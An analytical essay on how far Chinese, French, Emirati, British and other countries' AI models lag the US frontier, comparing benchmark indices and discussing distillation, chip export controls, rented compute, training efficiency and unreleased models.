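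In December, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reached another estimate of nine months by a different method. It adds two months to Epoch's seven-month average because American companies often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* makes the same point about Z.ai, which probably takes days to release a finished model, compared with months for OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument is plausible, but the two extra months are the ChinaTalk author's personal estimate. The nine-month total measures the lag between finished models inside laboratories, so it shouldn't go on a chart with lags between released models.

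Without such additions, the general estimates from late 2026 hardly differ from the older ones. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* observes that over the past year evaluations had consistently found Chinese models behind, while people kept describing China as "catching up".

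### Easy tests, hard tests and changed tests

In the first edition of Mozilla's report, open models trailed the best closed ones by 3.3 per cent on average, up from zero a little earlier, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report*. The gap was larger on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the hardest test of agentic work in that edition, where GPT-5.5 scored 83.4 per cent and the best open model scored 67.9 per cent, according to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*.

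Anthropic's model scored 83.4 on LiveBench, the same as the best American score on Terminal-Bench, but the gap was 2.3 points on LiveBench and 15.5 on Terminal-Bench. The scores come from different models and different months, so the exact ratio between the gaps means little, but closeness to the maximum score can't explain a difference that large. The kind of task matters more. Terminal-Bench tests work at a computer's command line, and CAISI and METR had already found Chinese models weaker at long practical tasks.

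The result for professional work fell in between. Mozilla's later report, which covers Kimi K3, shows Claude Fable 5 ahead by 92 Elo points on expert-graded tasks, according to NeuronFeed. On the usual Elo scale, Fable 5 would win about 63 of 100 comparisons. This was the largest gap on any benchmark run on both models.

The Artificial Analysis scores in the November article seem to show a much larger gap. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47. In August, the gap was 3 points, with Claude Opus 5 at 63 and GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 both at 60, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

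Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in between, moving to version 4.3 of the index in September. Tom's Hardware noted that Chinese models did somewhat worse on some of the added tests, such as one that measures how often a model makes up an answer. Two models have scores under both versions, which gives an idea of how the change affected scores. The new scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GLM-5.2*.

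| Model | Score in August, nine tests | Score on version 4.3, ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| GLM-5.2 | 53 | 39 |
| Gap in points | 10 | 12 |
| Gap as a share of the higher score | 16% | 24% |

Neither model had changed, but the gap grew by 2 points. Bloomberg reports its gap as a percentage, and by that measure the gap grew by half, mainly because both scores fell.

If this pair is typical, the new tests account for only a small part of the growth from 3 points to 18. Most of the rest would come from better American models and from a Chinese successor that improved less. But one pair is weak evidence. Kimi K3 may have lost more than GLM-5.2 did under the new version, in which case the tests account for more of the growth.

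Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 points, also fewer than the 51 of Opus 5, which came out on 24 July. Assuming that Artificial Analysis hadn't changed the index again by late November, K3.1 Pro was more than 3.4 months behind when it came out on 4 November, and it might have been much further behind.

Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, avoids the problem of changing tests by using one fixed index, the first version of Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. For each open-weight model since May 2024, he looks for the earliest closed model that had scored at least as high and counts the days between the two releases. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* gives some of his results:

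| Open-weight model | Days behind at release | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B (American) | 71 | 2.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 | 4.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 | 2.1 |

These are the strongest figures from the autumn for the view that the lag was shrinking, because the method is consistent and the three Chinese models get steadily closer. K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1, which was then two months old, so Zhang's "two to three months" is right on this index. By 3 December, with no better open model released, the lag had grown to 93 days.

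But as a fixed index ages, developers have more time to tune their models to its tests, and it may not measure the newest abilities at all. K3.1 Pro seems not to have matched even Opus 5 on the newer tests, although on the older ones it matched Fable 5.1, which came out more than a month after Opus 5. The lags on the two sets of tests, both from the same company, differ by at least 1.3 months. The older tests are better for comparing 2025 with 2026, while the newer ones better show how far behind K3.1 Pro is at the work people now want from a model.

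### Third in July, ninth in September

Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by 15 September, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company). The change of tests that month may also have lowered its rank by a place or two.

The drop from third to ninth is less serious than it sounds, because a rank counts models and one company can release several at once. OpenAI released three sizes of GPT-5.6 on the same day in July. On the ECI, which lists such versions separately, K3 was already eighth on its release day. By 1 September it was ninth, because Opus 5 had passed it. If only each company's best model counts, Moonshot was third on both dates, behind Anthropic and OpenAI.

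None of these ranks can be converted into months, because a follower with a constant lag will still fall in the ranking after every round of American releases and rise again when it releases its next model.

### The lag on Epoch's index

The ECI allows a direct comparison with 2025. The lags below are calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026, using the same method as for 2025.

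| Chinese model (2026) | American model it matched | Lag at release | Lag just before the next reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 (27 January) | o3-pro (10 June 2025) | 7.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus (31 March) | GPT-5 Pro (7 October 2025) | 5.7 months | 7.3 months |
| Qwen3.7-Max (19 May) | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 6.0 months | 7.9 months |
| Kimi K3 (16 July) | GPT-5.3 Codex (5 February 2026) | 5.3 months | 6.8 months on 1 September, still rising |

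(The table leaves out GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6, both from April. They raised China's best score without matching a newer American model, so the lag kept growing.)

Kimi K3 cut the lag to 5.3 months, the lowest point of 2026 up to September, but no lower than the 2025 lows of 4.3, 5.3 and 4.0 months. The peak before K3, at 7.9 months, was also within the range of the 2025 peaks of 8.4, 7.2 and 9.2 months. The highest peak came in March 2026, when China had gone two months without a model better than Kimi K2.5.

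K3's lag doesn't depend much on how one measures it. K3 has 157.3 points, and the next American model up, GPT-5.4 Pro from 5 March, has 158.6. If a score within 2 points counted as matching that model, K3's lag would be 4.4 months. Epoch also draws a straight line through the American frontier since September 2024. That line reached K3's score around 10 February, which makes the lag 5.1 months.

By the same line, the lag at release was 4.1 months for Qwen3-235B-Thinking in July 2025 and 7.6 months for Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. K3 therefore reversed much of the winter's increase in China's lag, but the lag was still no shorter than a year earlier.

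The 90 per cent interval for K3's score runs from 154.7, which the line passed in early December 2025, to 159.7, which it passed in mid-April 2026. So K3 could have been anywhere from 3.1 to 7.3 months behind, not counting errors in the line itself. That range includes all three lows of 2025.

Epoch's September table has no scores for GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the lag after that date depends on how good those three are. GLM-5.3 tied with K3 on Artificial Analysis's August index. If it scored a quarter of a point higher than K3 on the ECI, it would have matched GPT-5.4 Pro, but that would have shortened the lag by only 28 days. If neither GLM-5.3 nor V4.1 Flash beat K3 by that much, China's lag reached 8.9 months on 3 November, the day before K3.1 Pro came out.

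The next table gives the lag on 4 November for each score K3.1 Pro might get, assuming Epoch's other scores stay the same.

| If Kimi K3.1 Pro scores | It matches | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| 157.5 or less | GPT-5.3 Codex | 8.9 months |
| 157.6 to 160.7 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 8.0 months |
| 160.8 to 161.4 | GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | 6.4 months |
| 161.5 or more | Claude Fable 5 (9 June) or a later model | 4.9 months or less |

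If Moonshot kept up the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year after K3, K3.1 Pro would score about 161.6 and cut the lag to 4.9 months, within the range of the 2025 lows. If K3.1 Pro scored less than 3 points above K3, China would be at least eight months behind even on the day of a major release.

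## Countries other than the United States and China

In the table behind Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China, which runs to December 2025, only three other countries have a model with an ECI score. The best French model has 134.9 points, the best British one 116.4 and the best Emirati one 111.1, compared with 145.3 for China and 154.0 for the United States. (The British figure leaves out Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 3 Pro has the top American score here.)

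France was about 10 points behind China, or roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. By this measure, only one more country had gained the ability to build models near the frontier, though France had been about level with China in 2024.

The table gives the lag for each country's main models. All the lags except Microsoft's are calculated from Epoch's scores and release dates, with the same rule and 1-point tolerance as for China. For models weaker than GPT-4, the lag is a minimum counted from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023, because American companies had reached those models' level by then, if not earlier. Mistral Large 4's score is from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* and is on a different scale.

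| Country | Model | Released | Score | American model it matched | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 117.7 | none, weaker than GPT-4 | at least 8.9 months |
| France | Mistral Large 2 | 24 July 2024 | 127.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro (15 February 2024) | 5.3 months |
| France | Mistral Large 2, updated | 18 November 2024 | 128.9 | GPT-4o (13 May 2024) | 6.2 months |
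| France | Mistral Medium 3 | 7 May 2025 | 135.4 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (20 June 2024) | 10.5 months |
| France | Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 26 (other scale) | unknown | unknown |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon-180B | 6 September 2023 | 111.1 | none, weaker than GPT-4 | at least 5.8 months |
| United Kingdom | Stable Beluga 2 | 20 July 2023 | 116.4 | none, weaker than GPT-4 | at least 4.2 months, on American weights |
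| South Korea | none with an ECI score | | | | 5.9 months (Microsoft's estimate) |
| Canada | Command A | 13 March 2025 | none | unknown | unknown |

The French ECI scores come from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, which lists separate scores for the two versions of Mistral Large 2. The Emirati and British scores come from the December 2025 edition. Each model is compared with American scores from the same edition.

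### France: closer until 2024, then further behind

All the French models in the table come from Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023. Its Mistral Large 2 was the first French model at GPT-4's level, 16.4 months after GPT-4. China had needed almost 14 months. Mistral Large 2 also matched Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had come out that February, so France's lag fell to 5.3 months. (If Gemini counts as British, the model to count from is GPT-4 Turbo and the lag is 3.5 months.)

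The best Chinese model with a score that day was Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, at 125.7 points to Mistral's 127.6. France stayed ahead for eight weeks, until Alibaba released Qwen2.5-72B. The credible intervals of the two models overlap, and Epoch has no score for several Chinese models from that summer, so France may never have been second, though it was at least close to China.

China then pulled away from France. France's lag at release grew from 5.3 months in July 2024 to 6.2 in November and 10.5 in May 2025. Its peak lag also rose, from 9.1 months just before the November release to 11.8 just before Mistral Medium 3 came out in May. On the three release dates, the French model trailed the best American one by 2.4, 7.8 and 11.8 points. DeepSeek's R1 had passed Medium 3's level in January 2025, three and a half months before Medium 3's release.

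Mistral's place in the rankings also fell. The updated Large 2 ranked 11th of the 93 models tracked at its release, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)*, and Medium 3 ranked 25th of 115, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Medium 3*. The comparison is a little unfair to Mistral because Medium 3 was not meant to be its largest model.

The 10.5-month lag for Medium 3 is also less certain than it looks, because it would be 7.8 months if matching OpenAI's o1-preview were enough. Medium 3 is about half a point below o1-preview, which would count as a match, but 1.25 points below o1-mini, which came out the same day and set the frontier.

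The bigger problem is the uncertainty in Medium 3's score, which has a 90 per cent interval of 126.5 to 140.4. At the top of that range, the model would have matched o1-mini and been 7.8 months behind. At the bottom, it would have matched only GPT-4 and been more than two years behind. The French lag probably grew between 2024 and 2025. The lags, score gaps and rankings all suggest this, but they all depend on the same few benchmark results.

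The evidence is thinner after May 2025. Mistral's Medium 3 is still the highest-scoring French model in Epoch's December 2025 table, which would put France almost 18 months behind by then. That is probably an overestimate, because the table has no score for the newer version of Medium that Mistral released in August.

Only rough comparisons exist for 2026. Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.5* (2026) ranks that model, released in April, 32nd of 46 on Vals's own index and tenth of the 18 open-weight models. It solved 64.7 per cent of the SWE-bench Verified problems in the index, compared with 35.3 per cent for Mistral Large 3. CAISI measured 66.7 per cent for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and 63.0 per cent for GPT-5, released that August. If the two testers' results are comparable, Medium 3.5 was roughly eight to 11 months behind the US models in software engineering, but they may not be,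 because Vals uses only a subset of the problems and each tester sets up the models differently.

Mistral Large 4 scores 26 on Artificial Analysis's index and Medium 3.5 scores 5, so the new model is a large improvement. Converting the 26 into a lag is harder because the index's tests or scoring must have changed. In May, Design for Online's *Mistral* (2026) put Medium 3.5 at 39.2 on the same company's index, and a model with fixed weights doesn't lose 34 points in half a year.

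Artificial Analysis had moved to version 5 of its index by 28 October, when it announced that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the new leader (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a week later, so its 47 points and Claude Fable 5.2's 65, both reported in late November, may be version 5 scores. If so, K3.1 Pro's 47 can't be compared with Claude Opus 5's 51 on version 4.3, and it no longer follows that K3.1 Pro was more than 3.4 months behind.

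Mistral's 26 appears to be a version 5 score too. If all three scores are, France was 21 points behind China, and China was 18 points behind the United States. Converting the French gap to months would also require version 5 scores for American models from 2025 and early 2026.

### South Korea, the Emirates and Canada

Microsoft estimates South Korea's lag at 5.9 months, close to China's 5.3. This estimate can't be checked against the ECI, because Epoch's December 2025 table lists no South Korean models. Korean developers are active, though, and Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, which ranks models on realistic work tasks, included the Korean company Upstage in June 2026. A single estimate can't show whether South Korea's lag has grown or shrunk since 2023.

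The Emirates have more scores, but their record is hardly better. In September 2023 the Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon-180B. It scored 2 points more than Meta's LLaMA-65B, which was then six months old and probably not at the true frontier. The institute's next scored model, Falcon 2 11B, was much smaller and scored 3 points less than Falcon-180B. When it was released in May 2024, the Emirates still had no scored model at GPT-4's level, so their lag had grown to at least 13.9 months.

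Even that depends on Falcon-180B's score, which is very uncertain. Its interval runs from 102.3 to 128.3, and the upper end is above GPT-4's score. Epoch's table has no score for any Emirati model after May 2024, so it can't show whether the country has caught up since.

A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to explain Falcon's result. By Epoch's estimates, the institute used about five times as much computing to train Falcon-180B as Mistral used for Mixtral 8x7B, which came out three months later and scored almost 7 points more. (Epoch labels the Mixtral estimate speculative.)

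Epoch's table lists Command R+ and Command A, from Canada's Cohere, without scores. Epoch doesn't score models with too few benchmark results, and testers have less reason to spend money on models that nobody expects to lead. The missing scores are therefore weak evidence that these models were well behind the frontier, but they don't show how far behind.

### A lag in building and a lag in access

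The lags so far are building lags, meaning the time until a country's own laboratories reach a given level. A country also has an access lag, the time until people there can run a model of that level on their own machines, whoever made it. Open weights shorten the access lag but don't directly change the building lag.

On 28 May 2025, DeepSeek published the weights of its updated R1, which matched OpenAI's o1, released 5.3 months earlier. Anyone in France, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates with enough hardware could then run a model at that level. By the scores above, models built in France lagged by 11.2 months on that date. The best Emirati model with a score had not yet matched GPT-4, which was more than two years old.

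In early 2026, the lag in access was about the same as the lag between open and closed models, which averaged four months by Epoch AI's generous rule and six by its strict one. Epoch compares the average score gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Access to closed models can be even quicker, since a French company can often use an American model on the day it comes out. But the American developer can restrict or end that service, whereas it can't take back weights already downloaded.

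Open weights are useful only to those who can run them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, which take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory at two bytes each, enough to need a group of specialised servers. Alibaba's open Qwen 3.8 has only 27 billion, which take up about 54 gigabytes and fit on a single large AI chip. In August 2026, the programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Qwen 3.8 scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point less than GLM-5.2 (Willison, 2026). A small country or even a university department can afford to run a model of this size, though two models with nearly the same score on one index may still differ a lot at particular jobs.

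Open weights can also be a starting point for a country's own model. Meta released Llama 2-70B on 18 July 2023, and Epoch AI dates Stable Beluga 2, from the London company Stability AI, to two days later. Stability AI made it by training Llama 2-70B further on examples of instructions and answers. Stable Beluga 2 scored 116.4 on the ECI and Llama 2-70B scored 113.5, a difference well within the uncertainty of both scores.

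A more recent Emirati example, with closer ties to the state, is K2 Think, a reasoning model that Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi released in September 2025. The university built it on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B, whose weights had been published a year earlier, so starting from someone else's model doesn't guarantee that the result is close to the frontier. Chinese laboratories also build on other developers' models. DeepSeek, for example, distilled R1 into Meta's Llama as well as Alibaba's Qwen.

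Models like these make it harder to measure how far a country lags in building AI. If Stable Beluga 2 counts as British, most of the capability in the British score came from California. Counting only models trained from scratch in one country would be stricter, but it would leave out the skilled work of adapting a model to a national language or a particular industry, which may be all a country needs.

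A country that relies on this route depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their best weights. If Chinese developers stopped and nobody replaced them, models already downloaded would keep working, but the country's lag in access would grow by a month every month until its own laboratories produced a better model.

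## What makes the lag shorter or longer

Chinese laboratories depend on foreign work too. They learn from American models and research, and many train on American chips. In 2026 the US government and the American laboratories tried to restrict both, which makes that autumn a rough test of what keeps the lag short. The test is rough because several restrictions arrived close together and much of the evidence comes from anonymous insiders.

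### Imitation

A leader has to try many ideas that fail, while a follower can go straight to the one that worked. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told senators that a company's secret about how to train a model is often a few sentences long, and that researchers carry such secrets with them when they change jobs (*Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, 2026). Research papers and open weights spread more of this knowledge for free.

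Followers can also buy some of the training material that leaders use. Interconnects describes a growing trade in which American data companies sell to Chinese laboratories, which may be getting many of the same practice environments as American laboratories. In a practice environment, a model learns by trial and error on tasks that a program can mark, such as repairing software. A laboratory that trains on the same material and releases its model sooner will look closer to the frontier.

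Distillation has had most of the political attention. According to Toner, developers now use it largely to make training data. This can speed up or replace some stages of training, but it doesn't copy the model. To copy it, a thief would need the file of weights, which is probably several terabytes for a leading model.

Early in 2026, Anthropic attributed more than 24,000 accounts, which had held over 16 million exchanges with its models, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. By September it had reported nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges and named Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai among those responsible, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. The two figures cover different companies and perhaps different periods, so they don't show how fast the practice grew.

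On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, a different body from CAISI) issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies believe this gave the companies restricted capabilities faster and at lower cost, according to AFCEA's *CISA Warns AI Companies of Malicious Knowledge Distillation Campaigns*. CyberScoop quotes their claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

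Beijing called the accusations unfounded and said that many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot has credited Kimi K3's gains to changes in the model's architecture. In The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute pointed out that the American charge concerns unauthorised access to restricted capabilities, not distillation as such, so it is narrower than Beijing's reply suggests. She added that the allegations were still contested.

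Public evidence shows that distillation happens on a large scale, but it doesn't establish that distillation is central to Chinese developers' progress. Toner told the Senate in April that it was unlikely to be the only reason they follow so quickly, or even the main one. Interconnects also doubts that it is the major factor, citing GLM-5.3. Z.ai built that model on the same base as GLM-5.2 and improved it with much more post-training, the later stage of training that refines how a model does particular jobs. This post-training used more practice environments, more varied tasks and more compute. A developer can't get those environments, or the machinery to run thousands of them, by distilling another company's chatbot.

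But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that post-training is also the stage where distilled answers help most. (SI, for super intelligence, is the US government's current name for AI.) So the way Z.ai made GLM-5.3 shows that the company did a lot of its own work, but doesn't rule out that it also used outputs from American models.

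Events in the autumn are better evidence that distillation matters. Anthropic and OpenAI did more to detect and block it, and American laboratories also hid more of their models' reasoning. People familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot told Reuters that these safeguards had slowed both companies. Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly for this reason.

The safeguards didn't stop Chinese releases, though. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro early that month, and Z.ai released GLM-5.4 in the same week that Reuters reported the delay. Moonshot had also started distilling from Google's and Meta's models, according to one of the sources. A follower needs only one strong model to distill from, so a laboratory that restricts access to its own model gains little if a competitor of similar strength doesn't. Toner warned that measures strict enough to stop distillation would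 also turn away legitimate customers.

Distillation may shorten the measured lag more than the real one. In an April memo, reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost, as quoted by ASIS International. That would fit the repeated finding that Chinese models do better on short questions than on long tasks. Distillation isn't the only possible explanation, because short questions with checkable answers are also the easiest thing to train on without it.

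### Chips

Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said in January 2026 that American laboratories had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese ones. He added that Chinese companies used most of their compute to serve existing users, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). A laboratory in that position can't train as large a model or run as many experiments that might fail.

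American export controls are partly responsible for the lag. Since 2022, exporters have needed a US licence to ship Nvidia's H100 chip to China. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on the newer H200. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

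One condition of the new policy caps shipments of a chip to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships to customers in the United States, according to the Federal Register. That limit will stop rising once American buyers move on to newer chips. Beijing also reportedly urged some companies to pause their H200 purchases and buy domestic chips. The policy may therefore have given Chinese laboratories much less compute than readers of the headlines would have expected.

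Many of them also rented time on chips that somebody else owned. A rule from November 2023 already required a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese company's units abroad, as Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains. But a Chinese company could still rent chips in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and connect to them from Beijing.

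BIS (2026) restricted remote access to advanced chips on 15 November with a rule that took effect four days later. Chips bound for any data centre in the world now need a licence if the centre gives a company headquartered in China more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Reuters puts this at about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work count as one, and renting through an intermediary doesn't avoid the rule. The rule can also apply to chips that are already installed, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, with some exceptions.

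The rule can't explain much of the lag measured in 2026, because it came late and operators already serving Chinese customers had until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. GLM-5.5 was behind schedule before the rule took effect, though a source told Reuters that the rule could push the model's release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. Chan expects limits on rented compute to hurt models like this most during the first and largest stage of training.

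Moonshot is particularly exposed to losing foreign compute because it rents its compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It usually leaves six months between major releases, but a person with knowledge of the company said it expected that gap to be 12 months or more if it lost all foreign compute. In that case, Kimi K4 might not appear until around mid-2027.

Less frequent releases would lengthen the average lag. Suppose Moonshot were China's only leading laboratory and each release cut the lag to five months. If it released a model every six months, the lag would rise to 11 months before each new model and average eight. If it released one every 12 months, the lag would rise to 17 months and average 11. The real effect should be smaller because other Chinese laboratories release models in between, though some of them also depend on foreign data centres. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting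 firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that Alibaba relies on them heavily.

Chinese chips are the obvious substitute, but they are much weaker. Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT does at most 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion calculations a second), compared with 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. The Ascend has half the memory and moves data in and out of it at about a fifth of the speed. A laboratory can make up for this by connecting more chips if Huawei can produce enough of them, and China has plenty of electricity to run them. Reliability may be the harder problem, because a training run needs thousands of chips to work together for a long time. Triolo called 2027 a "critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain that.

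DeepSeek reportedly trained V4 on Huawei's chips, according to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026). If the report is right, domestic chips were good enough in April to produce a model that CAISI placed eight months behind the American frontier. Chan expects the restrictions to widen the gap at first, but he thinks they could make China's industry less vulnerable in the long run by forcing it to train more models on domestic chips.

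The lag fell from 14 months at GPT-4's level to about four months in September 2024, with export controls in force the whole time. The controls therefore didn't prevent China from narrowing the gap, but they may still have slowed it, because nobody knows how short the lag would have been without them.

### Cheaper training

Better methods and data steadily reduce the compute needed to train a model to a given level of capability. A follower without enough compute to reach that level today may have enough next year. A rough calculation can convert this into a lag, as an illustration rather than an estimate.

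Suppose the follower has *r* times less compute than the leader, and the compute needed for a fixed level falls by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen by a factor of *g* to the power *t*. The follower can afford that level when this factor equals *r*, so

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln r}{\ln g}$$

The table gives the result in months. The values of *g* are assumptions, spread widely because the answer depends so much on them.

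| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Follower has 5 times less | 10 times less | 20 times less | 100 times less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| 6 | 11 | 15 | 20 | 31 |
| 16 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 20 |
| 60 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 13 |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 give a rough idea of a realistic *g*. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 took about 21 times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V2, which matched it almost 14 months later. Putting both numbers into the formula gives a *g* of about 14. This is only one pair of models, and both scores are uncertain by several points. OpenAI may also have used more compute than it needed, which would make 14 too high.

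At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the compute would be about ten months behind, and one with a hundredth would be 21 months behind. China's measured lag in 2026 was mostly between five and eight months, so Lin's figures, taken at face value, predict a longer lag than anyone has measured. One likely reason is that he was comparing whole laboratories. An American company spreads its compute over many projects and hundreds of millions of users, so a Chinese company that concentrates on one model may come much closer to the compute behind a single American model. Imitation probably explains some of the remaining difference.

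The formula also holds the follower's compute constant. If the follower triples its compute every year, a tenfold disadvantage at a *g* of 3 puts it 13 months behind instead of 25. The formula also assumes that both sides know the same methods and use them equally well, which is untrue. Falcon-180B scored lower than Mixtral 8x7B despite using about five times as much compute. At a *g* of 14, a fivefold difference in compute is equivalent to seven months, so differences in skill can account for a good part of the lag.

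If *r* and *g* stay the same, so does the lag, even though reaching a given capability takes less compute each year, because the leader uses the same efficiency gains to move further ahead. Each doubling of *r* lengthens the lag by the time it takes the compute requirement to halve, which is almost eight months at a *g* of 3 and three months at a *g* of 16. If American compute doubled relative to Chinese compute every year, the lag would grow by that much every year.

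Demand from users can raise *r* even if neither side gains or loses chips. If a leader has ten times the follower's compute and spends half of it on research, while the follower can spare only a tenth because customers need the rest, the leader has 50 times as much compute for research. At a *g* of 16, this lengthens the lag from ten months to 17. The daily demand Lin complained about could therefore matter as much as the export controls, and a popular Chinese chatbot could add to that demand.

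### Models that stay inside the laboratory

All the measurements so far compare released models. At the conference where Lin spoke, Tang Jie, chief scientist of Z.ai, said this gives a misleading picture. He argued that "the gap between China and the US may in fact be widening" because American companies have many models they haven't released.

The arithmetic behind his warning is simple. If each side waits some time between finishing a model and releasing it, then

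$$\text{internal lag} = \text{public lag} + \text{American delay} - \text{Chinese delay}$$

Suppose Chinese laboratories release models as soon as they are ready, while American ones lengthen their wait before release from one month to four. If the public lag falls from seven months to five over the same period, anyone who looked only at released models would report that China was catching up, even though the internal lag had grown from eight months to nine.

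OpenAI's o3 shows how much the delay can matter. China's lag behind it, 6.7 months on Epoch AI's revised scores, becomes 10.5 months when counted from the announcement instead of the release. (The released version may have differed from the announced one, which would make the comparison less exact.)

According to Interconnects, release timing is probably the largest reason Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier. An American company tests a finished model for months, while a Chinese company can keep improving its own until shortly before release. This seems plausible, because two or three months of testing would be a large part of a lag of only five or six months.

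However, Tang's reason doesn't quite support his conclusion that the lag is growing. A stock of unreleased American models shows that the lag is longer than it looks. It would show a growing lag only if American release delays were also growing relative to Chinese ones, and Tang gave no figures for either. As a founder of one of China's leading AI companies, he had some reason to be generous to China, which makes his admission more credible, but a Chinese laboratory that wants more chips and money also has a reason to stress how far behind it is.

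Chinese labs may also be waiting longer to release finished models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages because of its hacking abilities. Selected security partners were to test it before Z.ai widened access and released the weights. If Chinese labs become more cautious as their models become more dangerous, the lag in public releases will grow even if the labs don't finish their models any later.

Holding a model back also puts the follower at a disadvantage. Nobody else can distil a model that only its developer can use, and the developer can already use it to help develop the next one. A long delay before release therefore makes the public lag look short while reducing what the follower can learn.

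When such a model comes out, the lead becomes visible all at once. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China called Anthropic's Mythos a "reverse DeepSeek". DeepSeek's R1 had surprised Americans with how close China was, and Mythos seems to have surprised some Chinese observers with how far ahead an American lab was.

### When Chinese laboratories close their models

Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through an API, as it did with some earlier flagships. This affects any estimate that uses open models as a stand-in for China, but it has no direct effect on China's lag behind the United States, because closed Chinese models count towards China's frontier too. On the day the closed Qwen3.7-Max cut China's lag on the ECI to 6.0 months, the lag for open Chinese models alone was 7.4 months and still rising.

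The indirect effects are harder to predict. Chinese laboratories learn from one another's open models, so if the best laboratory closed its models, the others might fall behind while the country's frontier stayed where it was. The laboratory could also earn more money for chips from a closed model, since competitors couldn't offer the same model at a lower price.

So far there is little evidence of a general retreat from open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro is open, and JPMorganChase sees cheap open models as part of a broader Chinese strategy to get the world to use Chinese technology. Z.ai reportedly earns $1 billion a year, largely from customers who run its models on their own machines, so companies like it have a commercial reason to stay open. According to Tom's Hardware, Qwen 4, which is closed, seems not to have been especially popular with users, so its example gives other companies little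 reason to close their models.

Closed models raise a problem for testers too. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of sending some of their own users' requests on to Claude. If that is true, someone testing a Chinese model through its developer's service might unknowingly be testing Claude. Testers can rule this out by running the weights themselves, but only if the model is open.

### AI that speeds up AI research

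Toner told the Senate that AI companies increasingly use their own models, sometimes unreleased ones, to do their research. A better model helps build the next one sooner. The leader has the best model, so it should speed up the most, and a small lead could become a large one.

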